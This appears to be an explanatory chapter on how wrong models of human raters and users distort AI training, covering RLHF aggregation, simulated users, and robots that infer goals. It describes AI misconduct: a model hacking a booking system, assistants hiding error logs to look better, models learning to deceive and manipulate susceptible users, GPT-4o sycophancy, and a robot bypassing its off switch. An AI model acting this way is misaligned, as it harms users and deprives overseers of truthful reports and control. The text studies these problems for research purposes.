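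Economists and philosophers dispute whether anyone can compare how strongly two people feel. Saying that B's supporters gain ten times as much requires putting everyone's feelings on one scale. The calculation that allows for mistakes does this by assuming that everyone has the same β, which their choices alone can't confirm. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

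With more than two answers, the fitted reward can rank one answer first even when most raters prefer another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks answers by how often each would beat a randomly chosen alternative, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats a randomly chosen alternative 60% of the time and B does so 70% of the time, so the reward model ranks B first.

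| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A. It wins only because the company included C, which nobody prefers to B. The majority could make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B's average would then fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, both below A's 60%.

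Hidden context does less harm if it adds independent random variation of the same kind to the value of every answer. The reward model then usually ranks answers by their average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters always pick the answer they prefer, no method can always recover that ranking from their comparisons.

They propose having the reward model predict a range of values for each answer. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the model's data is affecting the ratings. They tested this on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted a range,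 and scored each answer near the bottom of its range, did so 13.4% of the time. It recognised helpful answers nearly as accurately as the ordinary model (66.2% compared with 68.2%).

The result depended on the caution, because without it the new model preferred harmful answers 32.1% of the time. The experiment also tested conflicting instructions, which are easier to resolve than disagreements between people. Most people would agree that a chatbot should refuse to help with something dangerous, but a wide range of values doesn't determine which side a company should take on abortion.

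In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) measured how much people disagree. They asked 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers, and encouraged them to raise controversial subjects. In a sample meant to represent the US population, no model was a majority favourite. If people saw the most popular model's answer beside those of three others, they would rate it highest only 45% of the time.

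The choice of raters also affected which models did well. One of Google's models ranked four places lower with Americans than overall, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher with people from Africa. Some of this may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from only 100 people were very noisy. They also simulated letting groups of 100 Americans choose one model for everybody. All-white groups tended to choose better than representative groups for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white, a difference that the average alone would not show.

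Kirk and colleagues linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so that developers can look for disagreements before averaging the ratings, or train models for particular users. The profiles make these fixes possible but aren't evidence that they work. People rated answers from 1 to 100, partly to record how strongly they felt, but the researchers acknowledge that such scores are hard to compare between people.

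Companies have only partly stopped assuming that everyone wants the same thing. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It promised users more ways to adjust the default, but it still has to choose a default for people who want different things.

### Raters who see only part of the work

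*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a 2024 talk by the AI researcher Anca Dragan, describes a user who asks a language model to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The model hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees that she has a table and gives the model a thumbs-up.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only some of what happened and guess the rest. RLHF then rewards a policy for how good it looks to them:

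apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log of what it did. The assistant can hide error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user doesn't know there is something to fix. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried.

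1. If the assistant shows its errors, its work is worth (6 − 5)/2, or 0.5, on average. The rater sees what happened and judges it correctly.
2. If the assistant hides its errors, its work is worth (6 − 6)/2, or 0, on average. But the rater values an empty log at 0.2 × −6, or −1.2, so the work looks worth (6 − 1.2)/2, or 2.4.

Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide its errors. To prevent this, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

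Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem, which they call overjustification. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no trace unless the assistant prints a long report that the user doesn't want. If the rater assumes that silence means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to print the report every time.

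They prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong in their model, if the same events always look the same to the rater. A policy that looks as good as possible but isn't the best has a lower true value and a higher apparent value than one that is the best but doesn't look it. By the formula above, raters must therefore overestimate the first policy more or underestimate it less. The proof doesn't show how large the loss would be. Dragan, however, mentions an experiment by researchers at Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere in which human evaluators rated a model's work more highly after RLHF, although the work had become worse.

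One fix is to include the rater's guesses in the model of how she chooses. If the company knows that she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, it can look for the values that would lead someone with that belief to make her choices. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of their two examples, using a simulated rater and giving their program her exact beliefs. Ordinary training did not find the best policy in any of the four, while training with the corrected model found it in three.

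In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant would have hidden a failure, so her choices can't show that she values the two cases differently. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted the same ambiguity there.

Outside such examples, nobody knows exactly what each rater believes about the things she can't see. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in estimating these beliefs do little harm, but only when the ratings contain enough information to determine what the rater wants. They also suggest paying for some ratings from people who see everything, or letting raters question the model about what it did. Questioning the model works only if the company can get truthful answers from it, which is an unsolved problem.

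Current training still relies on this assumption whenever somebody rates an answer without seeing the web pages the model read or the commands it ran. Showing raters everything would not always help, because they may not understand it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about using AI to do safety research, argues that human approval of hard-to-supervise work does not indicate that the work is correct. Training directly on approval is therefore not enough for such work.

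### Preferences that a model can change

A language model can also change what its users want, much as a published forecast can change the waiting times it predicts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent this by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind. The designer then has to decide which of these reward functions to optimize.

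In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who then scores it at +100. The table shows five ways to judge the system.

| Whose judgement counts | Argument for it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | He is the one living through it | Converting him pays off from the third step |
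| Bob's at the end | People judge better in hindsight | Converting him pays off at once |
| Bob's at the start | The system gains nothing by changing his mind | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
| Those he would have had without the system | His views can develop naturally | The system can't help him improve on them, and may still influence him |
| Every possible Bob's, compared with doing nothing | Nobody can object to the result | The system can never do anything |

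Even a system that serves only a person's original wishes may have a reason to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. The system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there because that is what he wanted at the start.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, and each either rewards unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. They think RLHF for language models is closest to using the person's final judgement, since raters judge an answer after reading it. This rewards a model for winning raters over by any means, including flattery.

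Making the system plan only one step ahead would remove its incentive to convert Bob if his reactions count at each moment. But it would also increase the incentive to use a misleading headline, which gets a click immediately and loses the reader's trust later. A system that plans further ahead can account for that lost trust, but it also has time to influence people in ways that take many steps.

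Designers can't tell from the mathematics which influence is bad, because the numbers in Bob's example could be the same for someone who dreads swimming lessons and then loves to swim. Carroll and colleagues therefore doubt that there is a simple fix, or even a definitive standard. They still hope that AI systems can learn to make acceptable compromises, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

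Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on ratings from users it could influence or deceive. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model, then trained it to imitate those with a thumbs-up and avoid those with a thumbs-down.

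| Conversation | What users reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they want to do | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Hearing that the booking worked, when it failed out of sight | Lie about the booking or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice | Having taken the risk and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
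| Politics | Agreement | Agree with extreme views |

The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding this. They gave these users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers report that it also learned to target susceptible users when their backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible.

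Behaviour like this is hard to detect. Even if the model gave harmful advice in every conversation with the susceptible 2%, someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of it. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. Mixing in ordinary safety training data barely reduced the harmful advice, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, though in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to notice.

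These experiments had no real users, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. The results are also better evidence that a model can exploit people's existing wishes than that it will change those wishes. The therapy users wanted to do something harmful before the conversation began. The model's advice altered what users did and how they later rated it only in the conversations about risky choices, a setup the researchers call unrealistic. But the experiment with 2% of users shows that such tactics can succeed even if most people would not fall for them.

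Paid raters are harder to target because the language model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It can still learn tactics that work on the average rater. Companies lose some of this protection when they train on ratings from their own users, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### Approval and benefit

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

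OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

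Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured flattery. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The trial is clearer evidence that approval can mislead, since people liked a model that OpenAI withdrew within days. But approval was still of some use, because feedback from users after the release also helped the company notice the problem.

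*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which the answers people preferred were less helpful in one respect. Participants were less willing to take steps to repair a personal conflict after discussing it with a flattering model than with one that didn't flatter them. Yet they trusted the flattering model more, rated its answers as better and said they were more likely to use it again. One possible reason is that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The experiments measured only what people intended to do, and someone who was in the right may have had nothing to repair. Still, a company that trained a model on these ratings would be rewarding flattery that made people less willing to make up.

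People may also want one thing and choose another. Kirk's talk in *Putting the H Back in RLHF* describes research in which people's choices often conflict with their stated preferences, especially about how sociable an AI system should be. The smoker who wishes to quit has a similar conflict. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent such conflicts, and the reward model learns from whichever answer the person picks.

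After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people come to regret. It is less likely to help if the flattery changes what satisfies them, as with Bob, who is also satisfied in the long term. OpenAI also promised to test for flattery before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when users like the model. These checks don't assume that users approve of what benefits them, so they are a better safeguard than changing how thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are counted. But OpenAI presented the checks as plans, without evidence of how well they would work, and still described the ratings as often useful.

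Another fix is to rely less on people's ratings. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes training in which an AI system judges answers against written principles, either in place of human raters or alongside them. An AI judge doesn't enjoy flattery as a user does, and it can rate far more answers. However, people still have to write the principles, and Williams and colleagues expect models to find weaknesses in AI judges too. The AI judge they used as a filter missed some of the subtler manipulation.

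### How little anyone knows about raters

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and their colleagues think that the field has neglected the people who supply the judgements. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgement enters at every stage of training, from choosing the data to supervising the finished system, but that its psychology remains "strikingly under-examined". They list five weaknesses that research should address:

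- People's judgements are biased and depend on context.
- Their values differ and conflict.
- They have limited attention and can check only so much.
- They are bad at working out what would have happened otherwise.
- They can't verify work that is beyond their expertise.

The research on preference training partly supports this complaint. Siththaranjan and colleagues, Lang and colleagues, and Carroll and colleagues all make assumptions about people's psychology and prove results from them, while Williams and colleagues use simulated people. Kirk and colleagues studied real people, but mainly to find out what they prefer rather than how they reach a judgement or when they get it wrong.

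Better psychology could help with the errors that AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda focuses on, which are systematic errors by raters that more ratings won't average out. For example, the repair for partial observation requires a company to know what raters conclude from an empty log. Psychologists could find out by asking raters to guess what happened and comparing their guesses with the full record. But no experiment can decide how to weigh one person's wishes against another's, or whether Bob's old preferences should count for more than his new ones.

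## Testing agents on simulated people

Williams and colleagues had language models play their chatbot's users, so no real person received its advice about drugs. Designers also use simulated people because working with real people is slow and expensive. An agent may need millions of steps of practice, and few people would spend weeks blocking a delivery robot's path to help train it.

Suppose half the pedestrians on a street leave a robot a gap of 0.5 metres and the other half leave 1.5 metres. If the simulated pedestrians all leave 2 metres, the average is wrong. If they all leave 1 metre, the average is right but the variation is missing, so a robot that needs 0.8 metres will get past every simulated pedestrian but get stuck behind half of the real ones. A simulation could also match the average and the variation but be wrong about which people leave the narrow gap. That error matters only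 if the robot has to predict particular individuals.

### Overcooked

Agents that practise against copies of themselves have done well against human experts at games such as Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that this works because the games are competitive. In one of their examples, an agent chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the agent goes for a shared reward of 8, but its partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible result.

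To test this, they built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The game has five kitchens, including one so cramped that the cooks easily collide and one in which neither can serve a soup alone.

1. The researchers collected about 16 games between pairs of people for each kitchen and split them into two halves.
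2. They trained one network to imitate the people in the first half, and another to imitate those in the second.
3. Some agents practised with copies of themselves or with a small population of similar agents. Another practised mainly with the first imitation.
4. Each agent then played with the second imitation, which stood in for a new person.

Agents that practised with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but much worse with the simulated person. They struggled even to match a network that imitated people. The agent that practised with a human model did far better, though not as well as one that practised with the same model used in the test.

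Each of sixty people then played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant only after the researchers removed 41 games, mostly because people weren't trying to cook or got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, its advantage over the agent trained with exact copies fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

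Carroll and colleagues noticed that the agents trained without a human model adapted poorly to people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with a human model could either lead or follow.

Its advantage was smaller with real people than in the simulation. The researchers guess that people learned to work around an awkward partner, which the simulated person could not do. If so, the simulation was wrong about average scores because it left out an adaptation that nearly everyone makes.

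They also considered whether their agent did better only because the imitation was erratic and forced it to cope with more situations. They thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. Later researchers got good results by training agents with varied partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2023 paper, trained an agent to handle many different conventions and tested it with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the agent scored higher on average than an expert human partner.

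The partners' goals also need to vary. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose practice partners had different styles but all made onion soup. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent spoiled it by adding onions. The paper proposes adding practice partners with unusual preferences.

Researchers have kept using the 2019 imitations to test new agents, as in *BCR-DRL* (2024), which uses three kitchens where the imitations generally played about as well as an average person. But these simulated people never learn, so a good score with them doesn't show that an agent can cope with a partner who learns.

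### Language models that expect people to be rational

A language model can imitate almost anyone, unlike a simulated cook that can play only one game. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can predict how people choose, using 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10.

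When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule "take the gamble with the highest expected value". People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions.

On a sample of 1,000 problems, models that reasoned step by step also gave the same answer every time they were asked about a given problem, although people often disagree. If 60% of people choose a gamble and the model always predicts that they will, it is off by 40 percentage points, which was about GPT-4o's typical error. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational, but their correlation with people's choices was still at most 0.60. GPT-4o came closer to people's choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

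Liu and colleagues also had the models infer preferences from choices. The models ranked 47 choices by how strongly each showed a liking for a particular sweet, and GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Psychologists had already found that people, too, expect others to be more rational than those others really are. A simulated person who is too rational may therefore seem natural to a human judge, so designers can't validate one by asking people whether it is realistic.

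These were 2024 models, and gambles are a narrow test. But a more capable model is not necessarily a better stand-in. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that the leading reasoning models choose gambles almost as a perfectly rational person would. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that larger models become more human-like in tasks about preferences, but that advanced models often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs where people would not. Both papers test the models' own choices rather than their predictions of what people would choose, but a model playing a person also has to make choices.

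### Centaur

One remedy is to train a language model on what people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, and called the resulting model Centaur. They held out a tenth of the participants and several whole experiments for testing. The table converts their results into the probability that each model typically gave to the choice a person made.

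| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options, where similar tasks had two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | None available |

The rows can't be compared with each other, because some tasks are harder to predict than others. Within each row, Centaur did best.

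When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, it is usually given her earlier ones. A simulated person in an agent test has to continue from its own earlier choices, so small errors can build up. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur this way in three experiments. In one, which resembles choosing between two slot machines, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, with almost exactly the same spread. In another, some people plan ahead, some repeat whatever has worked, and some do both, and Centaur reproduced this mixture. In the third, Centaur predicted other players' choices in economic games. Like people, it was much better at predicting humans (64% correct) than an artificial player (35%).

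Centaur therefore got both averages and variety about right in these experiments. Critics doubt that this will hold elsewhere. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, question whether it understands its instructions. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they argue that Centaur learned statistical shortcuts in its training data instead of responding to what the questions mean. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) assess it as a substitute for experimental participants in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, and their title implies that they don't think it is ready. Critics in O'Grady (2025), *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, point out that Centaur remembers too many digits and reacts too quickly to be human.

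Other critics object that Centaur doesn't explain the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's answers doesn't show that a system thinks as they do. Binz agreed in a 2025 New York Times interview that Centaur doesn't yet offer a new theory of the mind.

An engineer who only wants realistic test subjects may not need a theory of how people think, but she should still worry about whether her simulated people have human limits. Her agent may put them in situations that no experiment in the model's training data covered, and a model without those limits may do things that no person could.

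### Digital twins

Centaur learned from thousands of people. A digital twin is a language model that answers questions as one particular person would, usually based on that person's answers to earlier surveys.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, made twins of 500 members of a German survey panel and tested the twins on 183 questions whose answers they had withheld. They compared 60 ways of making a twin. The highest accuracy was 78.8%, and the highest correlation between twins and people was 0.59.

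Accuracy can be misleading. If 79% of people answer yes to a question, a twin that always answers yes is right 79% of the time without capturing any differences between people. A correlation of 0.59 is evidence that the twins captured some of these differences, but it leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built similar stand-ins from what people had told a survey panel before 2023, then compared the stand-ins' answers with the same people's later ones. Using people's histories improved the match to the overall distribution of answers, especially on slow-changing subjects such as values. The stand-ins were of limited use for predicting individuals' answers, and they failed to reproduce how people's answers to different questions are related.

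Suppose half of the delivery company's customers care most about speed and half about price, and those who care about speed mostly live in the city centre. A set of twins could match this even split and still put the customers who care about speed in the suburbs. The company would then send its fastest robots to the wrong places.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) identifies five ways in which twins distort the people they copy, and its design was a good one for finding such errors. The researchers planned a series of new surveys and gave them to real panel members before giving them to the members' twins. They built the twins from an older dataset, so the twins could not simply repeat answers they had already seen.

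### Simulated customers

Language models also play the customers in tests of customer-service agents. In τ-bench, a widely used test, an agent works for a shop or an airline and must follow the company's rules. It passes if it leaves the company's database exactly as it should be and gives the customer any information the task requires.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the same agent, GPT-4o, and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had real people play the customer in 18 tasks of varying difficulty, which had an average success rate of 50% in earlier simulated runs. When Americans played the customer, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

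The two averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with real ones. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, its success rate fell to 39.0%. Some of these differences are probably due to luck, since there were only three tasks at each level and five simulated runs of each. An agent that can complete a task 30% of the time will fail all five runs about 17% of the time.

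The simulation also hid differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the latter group had only 22 members. The simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for Standard American English and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English.

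Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on all 165 shop and airline tasks. Their agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The table shows how GPT-4o's messages as a customer differed from people's.

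| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, so the agent didn't have to ask. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents.

The study combined six measures of similarity to people into a score out of 100. One group of people, compared with another, scored 92.7, while the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Four models that other researchers had trained to play users or behave like people also scored below the human group. A prompt based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to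 64.6.

Simulated customers were also poor judges of the agent. GPT-5.1 rated it as far more human-like than people did. People also often disagreed with the test's automatic grading, and thought 70.6% of the failed conversations had succeeded. The grading may still be right, because customers can't see the database and may not know that an order has gone wrong.

A simulated customer can ruin a test without changing the agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of one that volunteers its phone number, although getting the number is part of the agent's task. Developers are also starting to train agents on simulated users, and an agent trained on ones that volunteer information may never learn to ask for it. *UserProxyBench* checks whether simulated users follow their instructions, but one that passes could still be much more polite than real customers are.

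Simulated users can be more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often they will succeed. *MirrorBench* (2026) describes earlier research in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did, though only for maths tutoring and writing documents. If a simulation raises every agent's success rate by 10 points, the ranking stays the same. But the ranking can change if the simulation helps some agents more than others. Suppose agent A succeeds 80% of the time when customers volunteer all the information it needs and 50% when they don't, while agent B succeeds 75% and 70% of the time. A does better with simulated customers who always volunteer the information. If only a fifth of real customers do so, A will succeed 56% of the time and B 71%.

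### How to validate a stand-in

Suppose the delivery company wants to use simulated customers to test an agent that answers complaints. Its engineers can check them as follows:

1. Divide real customers into groups. Use one group's conversations to build the simulation and keep the others for testing it. If messages from the same person are in both sets, the simulation may do well just by remembering her.
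2. Compare two of the held-out groups with each other. No simulation can be expected to resemble people more closely than people resemble each other.
3. Compare the spread as well as the average. If real complaints average 30 words, the engineers should also check how many are under five words and how many are over a hundred. They should repeat the comparison for different ages and dialects.
4. If the agent has to adapt to individuals, check whether the simulation predicts each person's behaviour better than simply guessing the most common response.
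5. Test behaviour that the simulation was not fitted to. If the engineers built it from complaints about late parcels, they can try complaints about damaged ones, or have the agent make a mistake halfway through. The simulation should continue from its own messages, as it will in use.
6. Have people repeat some of the agent tests, including easy and hard ones, with at least two agents. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting whether the ranking and the main conclusions stay the same.

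Agreement among several different simulations can't replace the last step, because the simulated customers may all be too patient with the agent. If people rank the agents differently, the company should go by the people's results and find out how its simulated customers helped the wrong agent.

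## Acting on a model that may be wrong

A delivery robot will sometimes meet people who don't fit its model, however well its engineers test it. It can learn less from behaviour it can't explain, let a person overrule it, or choose a plan that works tolerably well under several models. For some tasks, engineers can avoid modelling people altogether.

### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

Suppose the user chooses the robot's route from the same four options five days in a row. The robot assumes she wants either a short trip or a quiet one. Each day she picks a route that is neither the shortest nor the quietest but goes past her mother's window.

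| Goal | Shortest route | Quietest route | Past the window | Fourth route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet trip | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the robot assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 3, it expects someone who wants quiet to go past the window 17% of the time, and someone who wants a short trip to do so 4% of the time. After five days, it considers the quiet goal about 900 times as likely as the short-trip goal. But both hypotheses predicted her choices worse than random guessing, which would give each route 25%. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so the robot doesn't notice that both predict poorly.

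*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes to remedy this by inferring β along with the goal. If β is 0, the person's choices look random whatever her goal, so the robot can't learn her goal from them. If the robot starts with equal confidence in β = 0 and β = 3, then after the five days it gives β = 0 a probability of 93%. It has learned almost nothing about her goal, and gives quiet a probability of only 53%. Her choices aren't random, but they look random to a robot that doesn't know about her mother.

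The robot's next step should depend on its job. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone could stop and ask what she meant, while one that only receives occasional corrections could ignore the ones it can't explain.

The full calculation is too slow when somebody pushes a robot arm that is already moving. For this case, the researchers compare the push with the weakest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about:

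estimated β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the weakest equivalent one, k is the number of directions in which a push can vary, and λ measures how much people dislike effort. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup and knows only about its height. If a person pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 1, the difference between the squared magnitudes of u and u* is 10 − 9, or 1. If she pushes down with 3 and sideways with 4, the difference is 25 − 9, or 16, so the estimate of β is a sixteenth as high, and she was probably trying to change something other than the height.

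The robot uses this estimate to calculate the probability that the correction concerns a feature it knows about. It then multiplies its usual change to the inferred goal by that probability, so a 10% probability makes the change a tenth as large.

To test the method for full demonstrations, the researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. When people kept the cup away from a laptop, a feature included in the robot's model, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a feature missing from the model, the robot had little confidence in any goal.

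Another 12 people corrected the arm while it moved. In tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, it ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour if it estimated β than if it used a fixed value. In the other tasks, the researchers found no significant difference. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes when the robot estimated β, but they didn't feel that it understood them better. The latter result is to be expected, because a robot that ignores a correction doesn't learn what the person wanted.

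The method fails when a wrong goal happens to fit. In one test, some people who were protecting their clothes also kept the cup away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. The user who wants fruit but keeps ordering doughnuts would also mislead the robot, since a liking for doughnuts explains her orders well. A low β may mean either that a goal is missing from the robot's list or that the person doesn't choose the way the Boltzmann formula assumes. The robot should learn less in both cases, but its engineers won't know which part of the model to repair.

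### The off-switch game

A robot that doubts its model can ask somebody who knows better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot has a reason to do this. In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass its off switch, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

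Suppose the robot is considering a shortcut through a courtyard. It thinks there is a 60% chance that taking it is worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because residents are asleep there. The user knows which is true.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, if the user never makes a mistake, because she stops the robot whenever the short cut is bad.

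Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Her decision gives the robot information about what she wants, and information that it is free to use can't make its expected result worse.

The robot has to model the person's decision to switch it off as depending on what is good for her. If it treats the switch as being pressed at random, waiting for her decision is never better than the best of its other choices.

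Real people make mistakes. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e

which is below 0 once e passes about 43%. The robot then does better to switch itself off, which is at least safe.

A confident robot is more worrying. Suppose it estimates a 95% chance that the short cut is good. Acting at once is then worth 8.5, and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the robot should bypass the user if her error rate e is above about 9.5%. This is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But if the robot's confidence comes from a faulty model, it will overrule a user who is right.

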